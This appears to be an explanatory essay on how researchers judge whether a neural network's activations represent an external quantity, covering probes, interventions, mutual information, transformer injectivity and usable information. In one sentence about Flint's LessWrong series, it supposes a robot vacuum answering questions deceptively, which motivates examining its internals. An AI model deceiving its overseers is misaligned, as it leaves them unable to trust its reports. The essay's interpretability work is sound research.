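# How to tell whether a neural network's internal variable represents an external quantity

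## What does it mean for an internal variable to represent something?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. Researchers call the list that a layer computes for a particular input an activation, written h, and use the same word for a part of the list or a function of it. Each activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1 8B. The numbers are unlabeled, but papers regularly report that something in an activation represents a property of the input or of the world, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the latitude of a city. Any such property is an external quantity, written Z.

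The claim that h represents Z is about how the network computes its answers, so it also has implications for how the network will behave on untested inputs. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table. A table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, however reliable it has been on smaller products, but a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them should be able to compute one. If a language model works like the table, its past accuracy is a poor guide to new cases. AI safety researchers also care about representation because they would like to read the information a model holds from its activations, since its output may not reveal it.

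The word "representation" has no agreed meaning. Yetman complains that in machine learning, nearly anything that sits causally between input and output counts as a representation. Neuroscience has used the word for much longer, but its meaning there is not obviously clearer. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) note that neuroscientists constantly appeal to representations but report high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence for one.

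### Singular and plural: a probe and an intervention

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The key next to the cabinets", the next word should be "is" rather than "are", because the subject is "key", although the nearest noun is plural. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task of this kind, in which a model succeeds if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. A model that succeeds across many such sentences must be getting the subject's number from somewhere. Let Z be that number, singular or plural. The question is then whether anything in h represents Z.

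One way to look is to train a probe, a separate and usually small model that receives h and predicts Z while the network under study stays frozen. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in h and compare the result with a threshold. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes and small non-linear ones on every layer of 25 models to predict a word's inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. On English text, the linear probes were right roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, in early and late layers alike. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the probes read the activation at the word itself, and knowing that the word is "keys" is enough to know that it is plural.

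A more basic limit is that a successful probe shows that the probe can extract Z from h, but the network itself may not extract it. Lasri and colleagues say that being extractable is necessary for a property to be used, but not sufficient.

To find out about use, an experimenter can intervene: change h partway through the computation, run the rest of the network on the altered numbers, and see what happens to the output. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, did this in six language models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In a late layer of each model, position along a single direction, a unit vector q, tracked the model's leaning towards singular or plural verbs. The intervention reflects the activation along that direction, around the average activation μ, and leaves the rest of h alone:

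h′ = h − 2[(h − μ)·q] q

On "The key next to the cabinets", this flip lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Some of that effect is there by construction. Schiffman chose the direction by looking at what most affects the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", so it would be odd if moving along it left those verbs alone. The more telling result came from longer passages, where Schiffman kept applying the flip as the models wrote. The errors spread to verbs that had played no part in choosing the direction, as in "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". That is what one would expect if the direction stands for number in general, and not for a handful of verb forms. (Causal abstraction is a stricter relative of this kind of test: it checks whether a network and a simpler algorithm respond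 alike to matching interventions.)

Probes and interventions can give different results. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study Pythia-70m, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. The researchers found that more features marked plural nouns than affected the verb when altered. They also found a feature whose ordinary values, at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees", followed the grammatical number of "dog" and not that of "man". Yet forcing this feature to a high value at the same position consistently pushed the model towards a plural verb, so an experimenter with only the intervention result might well conclude that the feature represents a plural subject.

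### Entropy and mutual information

The weakest thing that "h represents Z" could mean is that h tells us something about Z. Information theory makes this exact. The entropy of Z is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible values z and the unit is the bit. If half the subjects in a body of text are singular and half are plural, then H(Z) = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If nine in ten are singular, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "singular" will usually be right.

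The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once we know h. To compute it, take each possible value of h, work out the entropy of Z given that value, and average the results, weighting each value of h by its probability. Mutual information is the difference that knowing h makes:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

In the text where singular and plural subjects are equally common, suppose h is a single bit that matches the subject's number, Z, 90 per cent of the time, whether the subject is singular or plural. Our uncertainty about Z is 1 bit before we look at h and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the mutual information I(Z;h) is about 0.53 bits. A variable that is right nine times in ten therefore carries only about half of the available information. The mutual information would be 1 bit if h always matched Z and 0 if it matched half the time. In general, mutual information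 is 0 exactly when the two variables are statistically independent. Pohl and colleagues divide I(Z;h) by H(Z) to get a score between 0 and 1, which they call the sensitivity of the internal variable to the external one.

Mutual information is symmetric. In Yetman's example, seeing smoke reduces our uncertainty about whether there is a fire, and learning that there is a fire reduces our uncertainty about smoke by the same amount. We might use smoke as a stand-in for fire when deciding whether to send firefighters, but hardly anyone would say that a fire represents its smoke. Carrying information seems to be part of representation, and the disagreement is over what else representation requires.

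### Four aspects and three levels

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers from philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists by four properties an internal state may have. The state may carry information about something. That information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be usable, meaning it is in a format that downstream processes could extract it from. And it may be used, meaning the state has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour.

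A variable can have some of these four aspects without the others. Wall texture normally doesn't help a rat find food in a maze, so a brain state from which one could easily read the texture has a usable format without being useful. It would become useful if the rat started looking for a good place to climb out. Signals in the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which may matter a great deal to the animal, but not in a usable format, because extracting it takes a lot of further processing.

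Whether a format is usable also depends on the reader. In one of the paper's examples, an encrypted file could be said to represent its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. Neural network researchers usually use a linear probe as a stand-in for the reader. Usable information, a variant of mutual information, counts only what a specified family of predictors can extract, which makes the choice of reader explicit.

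Baker and colleagues build three levels of thinking about representation from the four aspects. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Heart rate represents excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the input. Yetman objects to this loose usage, but it is good enough for plenty of work, such as studying how much of the input a layer preserves, and it avoids arguments about definitions. However, Level 1 doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of things. We would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, but its state still depends on the scene as strongly, in statistical terms, as it did before.

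At Level 2 the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. Most probing belongs at this level. It can show how a system could do what it does, which is sometimes enough. For example, an engineer adapting a trained network to a new task needs the right information to be in a form that the new training can exploit, whether or not the original network used it. However, the researcher has to decide what counts as useful and which decoder to try, and a state can carry useful, decodable information without affecting anything.

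Level 3 counts a state as a representation only if the system uses it. For example, interfering with MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex, changes the monkey's judgements about the direction of motion, which is a large part of why neuroscientists say that MT represents direction. One drawback of this definition is that a causal role does not settle what a state is about. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain mediates its response to prey, and they still argue over whether the activity there means "frog food" or "small moving objects". Another is that Level 3 excludes states that will matter only later. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound has a stored pattern that does very little until they learn the language.

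The paper stresses that later levels are "not necessarily more correct than the earlier levels", because different levels suit different research. This seems right, since an engineer reusing a network has no reason to prefer Level 3. But problems arise when someone uses evidence from one level to support a conclusion at another, such as citing a probe's accuracy to explain how a model produces its answers. Baker and colleagues think it is reasonable to guess that a system probably uses information that is present, relevant and easy to decode, but they add that this guess is not always justified. In their informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers said they think about representation at a higher level than the one at which they publish, and nobody reported the reverse. Presumably this is because causal evidence is harder to get.

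Philosophers who write about language models tend to require Level 3 or more. Yetman requires that the state play a mechanistic role in behaviour related to Z. Jacqueline Harding (2023) requires that an activation carry information about Z, that the system use this information, and that the activation could in principle misrepresent Z.

### Three small networks

A toy example shows how these ideas differ. The input is two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The external quantity is Z = a XOR b ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Three networks receive this input, and each has an activation made of two numbers.

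| Network | Activation h | Output | I(Z;h) | Can a linear probe read Z from h? | Does the output follow Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (a, b) | a | 1 bit | No | No |
| B | (a, Z) | a | 1 bit | Yes | No |
| C | (a, Z) | Z | 1 bit | Yes | Yes |

Of the four equally likely inputs, two give Z = 0 and two give Z = 1, so H(Z) = 1 bit. In network A, a and b together determine Z, and in networks B and C, the second number in h is Z, so H(Z|h) = 0 in all three. The mutual information I(Z;h) is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit in each network, the highest possible value.

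In A, however, neither a nor b alone helps predict Z, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either one. A linear probe that uses both numbers can't get every input right either. Suppose it computes s = ua + vb + c and answers "1" whenever s is above 0. To be right on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), it needs v + c > 0 and u + c > 0, so u + v + 2c > 0. To be right on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, so u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These requirements contradict each other, so a linear probe can be right on at most three of the four inputs. A probe that can multiply a and b can compute Z exactly, because Z = a + b − 2ab.

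B and C have identical activations, so every probe will give identical results on them, but they use h differently. Their outputs disagree whenever b is 1, and changing the second number in h from 0 to 1 changes C's output but not B's. Network A is harder to test because no single number in its activation holds Z. Flipping b changes the XOR of the two numbers but not the output. Flipping a changes both, but the output changes only because it is a copy of a, so an experimenter who flipped only a could wrongly conclude that the output depends on the XOR.

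At Level 1, all three networks represent Z, and at Level 3 only C does. Level 2 is less clear. A fails if "usable" means linearly readable, but passes if the reader can multiply. B has Z in a convenient format, but Z is independent of a, the quantity B has to output, so Z is no use to B in producing it. A and B also give the same output on every input, so no test based only on inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

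## Is mutual information enough?

The three toy networks all carry 1 bit about Z, although only one uses it. That may not be a problem if representing Z just means carrying information about Z, and what a network does with the information is a separate matter.

Two properties of mutual information support this view. First, it doesn't depend on how the network encodes Z. If f is any invertible function, then I(Z;f(h)) = I(Z;h), so it is the same whether a network stores a city's latitude in one number, spreads it over thousands, or uses a scheme that no researcher has thought of. Second, if I(Z;h) = 0, then no probe or later layer can use h to predict Z any better than it could by ignoring h. On almost any account, h then doesn't represent Z, and we can conclude this without choosing a decoder.

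The view also has a history in philosophy. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge in terms of information. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* describes information as "perfectly objective". The information a signal carries is determined by the condition at the source on which the signal lawfully depends, and perceptual knowledge is an internal state that depends on this information. Dretske set a strict standard, under which a signal carries the information that a subject is plural only if, given the signal, the probability that the subject is plural is 1. The variable that matches the subject's number nine times in ten would fail this standard, although its mutual information with Z is 0.53 bits. People who measure neural networks generally use mutual information, which is an average and is less strict.

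### Why the best probe is the right one

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers who want to know the amount of information should use the best-performing probe available, however complicated it is. The usual advice was to prefer simple probes, because a complicated one might learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the network.

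The argument rests on a bound. For each activation h, a probe assigns a probability q(z|h) to every possible value z. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(z|h), taken at the value that turns out to be correct, and it is low when the probe gives high probability to right answers. If p(z|h) is the true probability of z given h, then

cross-entropy = H(Z|h) + average KL(p‖q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Z|h). Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

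I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

In this example, the variable h matches grammatical number 90 per cent of the time, and singular and plural are equally common. Each probe in the table below predicts singular or plural according to h, so each is right 90 per cent of the time. The probes differ only in how much probability they assign to that prediction.

| Probability on the guess | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on I(Z;h) (bits) |
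|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The true value is 0.53 bits. Only the probe with the right level of confidence reaches it, and the others give lower estimates. A probe can exceed the true value only by luck on a small test set. Someone who had trained only the last probe might conclude that h is unrelated to Z.

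This is why a better probe is always preferable for measuring information. For English part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), Pimentel and colleagues estimate that the entropy H(Z) is 3.61 bits. Their probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on activations from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A simpler probe with a higher cross-entropy would have given a lower figure for the same activations.

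It also means that a failed probe proves very little, because the cross-entropy is high whether the information is missing or the probe was bad at finding it.

On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe found Z in the activations or merely learned the task, because if the probe predicts Z from h on new text, then h has the information. This is one reason Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks, which penalise a probe for being able to memorise. I think the reasoning is sound if the question is how much information is present. But for a whole activation, we usually know the answer before training a probe.

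### Why every layer carries everything

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory. For any function g,

I(Z;g(h)) ≤ I(Z;h)

Anyone who has h can compute g(h), so g(h) can't contain more information about Z than h does, though it may contain less.

Now apply this to a network. Let x be the input text and let h = f(x) be the activation at some layer. The network computes h from x and nothing else, so

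I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;x)

Suppose also that f is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations. Then each activation comes from exactly one input, and some function f⁻¹ recovers it: x = f⁻¹(h). Applying the inequality again, this time to f⁻¹, gives

I(Z;x) = I(Z;f⁻¹(h)) ≤ I(Z;h)

Together, the two results imply that I(Z;h) = I(Z;x), so the activation carries exactly as much information about Z as the raw text does. The derivation doesn't depend on which layer h comes from, what Z is, or whether the network has been trained.

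The toy networks illustrate this. In networks B and C the activation is (a, Z), which determines b, since b is 1 exactly when a and Z differ. So the activations in all three networks determine the input (a, b) and must therefore carry the full bit about Z.

Suppose a language model's prompt x contains a very large number, and let Z be the last digit of that number's smallest prime factor. The number determines Z, so H(Z|x) = 0. If the network is injective, then H(Z|h) = 0 as well, so h carries all the information about Z even if the model can't factor numbers. The same is true of an injective network with random weights. If carrying all the information about Z were enough to represent it, both networks would represent Z.

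Pimentel and colleagues conclude that if BERT gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. We therefore learn about the sentence, not about BERT, when we measure that information.

### Do transformers keep their inputs apart?

All of this depends on injectivity, which means that different sentences get different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues treated this as a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share a vector.

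That argument is plausible, but it isn't a proof, and there is a reason to doubt it. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, have parts that give the same output for different inputs. For example, many include a normalisation step that subtracts the average from a list of numbers, so adding 5 to every number on the list doesn't change the result.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that these parts almost never cause a collision between two actual prompts. Their theorem covers transformers that read text from left to right, and the activation at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The proof goes roughly as follows:

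1. Take two different prompts, and let D(θ) be the squared distance between their activations when the network has weights θ. A collision means that D(θ) = 0.
2. The operations in a transformer are smooth in a strong sense, called real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve drawn on a plane.
3. D is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts. It is enough to make one attention head (a component that copies information between positions) look at the first place where the prompts differ.
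4. Random initial weights therefore have probability 0 of causing a collision. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
5. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't squash a region of weights with positive volume into a set with none. So the probability is still 0 after any finite number of steps.

Someone could still build a collision deliberately. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same initial vector, swapping one for the other changes nothing.

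Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, compared the activations of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. The researchers then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions after comparing over 343 billion pairs in each of two smaller models.

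The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers a prompt from a layer's activations, one token at a time, by trying candidates until the resulting activation matches the observed one. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the activations at every position in the layer, not just the last. When a probe fails to find some property of the prompt in these activations, the information is usually still there.

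As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out, a transformer is invertible when its inputs are restricted to text, but not when they can be any list of vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem from activations to outputs. The probabilities that a model assigns to the next token almost surely identify the whole prompt, so they also carry full information about every property of the prompt. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, rely on injectivity when they assume that activations contain enough information to predict an algorithm's variables.

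### What rounding changes

The theorem applies to real numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers round, so some different prompts must produce the same activation. At 16 bits each, the 4,096 numbers in an activation of Llama-3.1-8B allow 2^65,536 different activations. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible activations, though nearly all of those prompts are gibberish.

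Collisions among ordinary prompts are harder to produce. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, collected activations from several LLaMA and Qwen models on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. No prompts collided at the original 16-bit precision or when the activations were rounded to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, concentrated in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found no collisions. These results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still differ by small amounts, while rounding the activations merges any that are close enough.

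For most quantities, a few collisions would hardly change I(Z;h), but rounding can erase particular ones. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final activations of two prompts that differ only by a repeated last token get closer as the prompts grow. Eventually the gap is smaller than the computer's rounding error. If Z is whether a very long run of the same token has an even or odd length, rounding may have erased Z from the final activation.

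Rounding also makes mutual information more useful for small parts of an activation. In exact arithmetic, the injectivity proof seems to work even for a single number in h, which would mean that one neuron carries the entire prompt. But a number stored in 16 bits can carry at most 16 bits of information, and may well carry none about a given Z. Measuring the mutual information between Z and a particular neuron or direction can therefore be informative. The argument that mutual information is trivial applies to whole activations, which most probes take as input.

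### BERT against a dictionary

If the activations contain everything in the sentence, perhaps the interesting question is how much they contain beyond something simple. Pimentel and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind. A control function c takes an activation and throws most of it away. Their control functions keep only the identity of the word, with no trace of the sentence around it. The gain is the difference this makes:

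gain = I(Z;h) − I(Z;c(h)) = H(Z|c(h)) − H(Z|h)

By the data processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. It equals the information that h provides about Z when c(h) is already known.

In 2020, the researchers estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For the control they used fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, so "love" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb. For each estimate they trained 50 multi-layer probes and kept the best one. The table gives some of the results for part-of-speech tags, in bits.

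| Language | H(Z) | Cross-entropy with BERT | Cross-entropy with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, each time by less than 9 per cent of H(Z). Labelling the grammatical relation between two words depends more on context, and on that task BERT beat fastText in every language, but its largest advantage was about 12 per cent, in English.

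The negative gains can't be real, because BERT's activations can't contain less information than the word identities one could compute from them. The probes came closer to the true values with fastText than with BERT, presumably because fastText's vectors were easier to learn from with limited training data. So the experiment was meant to measure information, but much of what it measured was how easily a probe could extract that information.

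Suppose that the probes had been perfect. The gain would then be the information that a sentence provides about a word's part of speech once we know the word. That is a fact about English or Korean, and any injective network would give the same number. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and recommend that the field turn to ease of extraction, which they didn't attempt to define. (They did point to one possible attempt by other researchers, the work that introduced V-information.)

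### Infinite values and finite samples

Grammatical number has two values, so I(Z;h) can't be more than 1 bit. Latitude is continuous, which causes a different problem.

Let Z be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose that h = Z. For any n, knowing h gives us the first n binary digits of Z, which are n bits of information, so the mutual information I(Z;h) is infinite. It is still infinite if h is Z divided by a billion, because the division is invertible. A deterministic network with continuous inputs, such as idealised images, will often have infinite mutual information between its input and every layer.

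Researchers have sorted activations into bins to get finite estimates, but these depend on the choice of bins. Suppose each bin has a width of 1/1024. If one layer computes h₁ = Z/32, its values fall into 32 bins, and the estimate is 5 bits. If the next layer multiplies by 32, so that h₂ = 32h₁ = Z, its values fill 1,024 bins and the estimate is 10 bits. The estimate doubles, even though by the data processing inequality the second layer can't have more information about Z than the first. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the second layer receives the exact value of h₁, not its bin number.

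Binned estimates of mutual information caused confusion in the study of how networks learn. Some researchers had reported that networks discard information about their inputs late in training. Saxe and colleagues found in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that this pattern depended on the function each neuron applied to its input, and that it was absent with a very common choice of function. Goldfeld and colleagues explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the true mutual information in such networks is typically either infinite or constant, and that the binned estimates were tracking how tightly the activations clustered together. They added random noise to each neuron's output, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it vary, but this requires researchers to choose how much noise to add.

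Large values of mutual information are also hard to certify, even when they are finite. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, a guaranteed lower bound can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Suppose that in N samples, every value of Z is different and so is every value of h. We would expect this if Z had infinitely many values and h always identified the right one. But it is also likely if Z has only a few times N² equally likely values, because repeats are rare until the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possible values (the birthday problem). In that case, I(Z;h) is at most slightly more than 2 log₂ N bits. The samples look the same in both cases, so no valid lower bound can be much higher than that, or about 40 bits for a million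 samples.

That is plenty if Z is whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a sentence is true, but it is a severe limit if Z is something like the contents of a paragraph.

### The rock and the video recorder

So far the problem has been that a network's activations carry too much information. Alex Flint found the same problem with physical objects. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) opened a series of LessWrong posts about what it means, physically, for knowledge to accumulate somewhere. Flint wanted to be able to tell, for example, whether a robot vacuum has acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, in which case its owner might want to switch it off. Because the machine might answer questions deceptively, the test would have to examine its internals.

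Mutual information is a natural candidate for a test of representation. Flint imagines a computer that uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container, then stores the object's position in memory. The memory looks nothing like the container, but if we ran the scenario many times with the object in different places, we would find mutual information between the memory and the position, however the computer encoded it.

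However, light from the object also falls on the computer's case. Each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond, so over time the case accumulates a great deal of information about where the object is. A rock orbiting the Earth accumulates an enormous amount of information about human affairs in the same way. It seems wrong to conclude that the case knows where the object is, or that the rock knows about us.

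Flint next tried to exclude rocks by considering only systems with a digital level of description, such as the zeros and ones in a computer. But a machine that merely records everything it observes still qualifies. Measured by mutual information, it would know more than a person who has forgotten the details but can build models and act on them. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in the series, points out that mutual information doesn't distinguish raw sensor data from useful models derived from it. I think the data processing inequality makes the problem a little worse. A model computed from a recording can't contain more information about the world than the recording does. So if knowledge is mutual information, working out what a recording means can't add to it and will usually reduce it.

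Some of Flint's readers were not persuaded by the counterexamples. A commenter called duck_master accepted that the rock has knowledge, because someone who examined it at the quantum level for long enough could learn about human affairs from it. Someone who could examine it only as an ordinary object would learn roughly what it is made of and where its largest cracks are, and duck_master held that this is all the rock knows at that level. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view. The reply was that an object can lack knowledge of a particular fact if it has no relationship to that fact.

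This is a consistent and acceptable use of the word "knowledge", but it doesn't help Flint, who wants to find information that is ready to act on and is less concerned about a vacuum that has only stored videos of people. It helps even less with a transformer. The full set of activations always contains facts about the prompt, so the test would give the same result for every model.

After Flint objected, duck_master suggested that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on. A computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes would not have actionable knowledge, because nobody could feasibly recover the observations from them. Flint doubted that simplicity is enough. Marks on a piece of wood that record the moon's position each night are very simple, but they don't equip anyone to act the way a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does.

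Other readers wanted to keep mutual information but require that it remain when measurements are less precise. The imprint on the computer's case depends on tiny details, so it should disappear under coarser measurement, while the position stored in memory would remain. Similarly, moving a few of the rock's atoms would change what it records about human history, but moving a few of a ship's atoms wouldn't change its crew's map of a coastline.

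Requiring the information to survive added noise seems to me the best repair, and it is close to what Goldfeld and colleagues do. It deals with the rock and the case, but not with the recorder, because a good video survives a little noise. It also doesn't deal with the prompt that contains a very large number. If the number's digits are robustly present in the activations, so is all the information about its prime factors, whether or not the model has computed them.

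One reader questioned whether the rock has much mutual information with human affairs. Suppose A and B are random strings of bits, and C records where they differ. If B is completely random and independent of A, C reveals nothing about A to someone who doesn't know B. Like C, the marks on the rock depend on more than one thing. They depend on human affairs, but also on countless other influences that nobody knows. If we treat those influences as uncertain, the marks may carry very little information about human affairs.

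Mutual information doesn't depend on the decoder, but it is defined only relative to a probability distribution, so someone has to decide what is uncertain and what is fixed. This weakens the claim that information is objective. For a neural network, the decision is mostly a choice of inputs. If the subject and the noun nearest the verb always have the same number in the test sentences, a variable that tracks the nearest noun's number will have maximal mutual information with the subject's number. If the researcher added sentences that begin "The key next to the cabinets", the mutual information would fall.

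One commenter proposed treating mutual information as a starting point for richer notions of knowledge. Any mutual information would count as "knowledge" in a very basic sense that applies to every physical object. The next notion would be know-how, the ability to take part successfully in some pattern, as a screw fits into a threaded hole. Information would then be accessible, relative to a goal, if having it helps the system achieve that goal. An event near a sleeping person may slightly rearrange their cells, which creates mutual information but doesn't help them do anything.

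Flint liked the idea of starting simple, but replied that the definition now needs an account of goals. The objection is fair if we want to find knowledge in an arbitrary physical system. It is less serious for a language model, because predicting the next token, which the model is trained to do, is at least one candidate for the goal, and the later layers are an obvious candidate for what reads the variable.

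## Does it matter how easily the information can be decoded?

An encrypted message determines the plain text, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But someone who intercepts it without the key learns nothing useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that a measure of information should depend on what the reader can compute. On this view, an activation that holds the digits of a very large number needn't count as representing the number's prime factors, because a realistic reader couldn't compute them from the digits.

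### Information for a limited reader

The definition begins with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use. V might contain all linear probes, or all networks of a certain size. Each predictor f takes an activation h and assigns a probability to every value of Z, and it can also make a prediction without seeing h. The V-entropy of Z given h is the lowest average log-loss that predictors in V can reach:

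H_V(Z|h) = lowest average of −log₂ f[h](z), over all f in V

V-information, or usable information, is the improvement that comes from seeing h:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z|nothing) − H_V(Z|h)

Log-loss is the same as the cross-entropy that Pimentel and colleagues used, but they wanted the best probe of any kind, while here the best probe has to come from V. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. The definition also requires that, for any prediction a member of V can make, V contains a predictor that makes that prediction whatever the value of h. A probe can therefore always ignore h, so usable information is never negative.

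Suppose a spy intercepts thousands of long reports, half of which order an attack. Let Z be whether a given report does, so H(Z) = 1 bit. The sender has encrypted the reports with RSA, which someone could break with unlimited computing power but not with any realistic amount. The encrypted text therefore has 1 bit of mutual information with Z. Let V be a family of text classifiers that can recognise an order to attack in plain English but can't break RSA. On the encrypted reports, they can do no better than give even odds each time, for a log-loss of 1 bit, so there are about 1 − 1 = 0 usable bits. On the plain text, their log-loss is close to 0, so there is about 1 usable bit. Decryption raises the usable information from about 0 bits to about 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

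This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which concerns a reader who can compute anything. Such a reader gains nothing when someone else decrypts a message, because they could have done it themselves, but a reader with limited computation does gain. In the same way, early layers of a network can make information usable by later layers or a small probe. Processing can also reduce usable information, as encryption does. The cases where fastText outperforms BERT may be another example.

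Unlike mutual information, usable information can also depend on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but factoring their product is very hard. For a decoder limited to feasible computations, the primes therefore contain far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The researcher only has to find a good predictor in V, and can ignore patterns that predictors in V can't use.

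*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applied the measure to datasets. In one collection of tweets, the text gave a small language model 0.649 usable bits about whether a tweet was hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. A list of the offensive words in the tweet gave 0.563 bits on its own. Conditional V-information measures how much the full input adds when the model already has a simple feature of it, such as a list of its offensive words.

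### The toy networks again

In network A, the activation is the pair of input bits (a, b), and Z is a XOR b. Let V be the logistic predictors. These are linear probes that turn their weighted sum into a probability:

f(Z = 1) = σ(ua + vb + c), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The average log-loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of u, v and c, so any point where its gradient is zero is a minimum. The gradient is zero at u = v = c = 0, because the contributions from the two inputs with Z = 1 cancel those from the two with Z = 0. At that point the predictor always outputs ½, so its average loss is 1 bit. Therefore H_V(Z|h) = 1, and A has 1 − 1 = 0 usable bits.

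In networks B and C, the second number in h is Z. The predictor σ(k(Z − ½)) has a log-loss of log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)), which approaches 0 as k grows, so both networks have 1 usable bit.

A linear probe can still be right on three of A's four inputs, which would give it 75 per cent accuracy even though the usable information is zero. The probe would have to be confidently wrong about the fourth input, and the penalty for that outweighs its gain on the other three.

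For predictors that can also use the product ab, A has 1 usable bit as well.

### The cost of learning the readout

V-information depends on the best predictor in V, however hard that predictor is to find. If V is large, it may include both simple rules and enormous lookup tables, with no penalty for using a table. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose penalizing the predictor's complexity as well.

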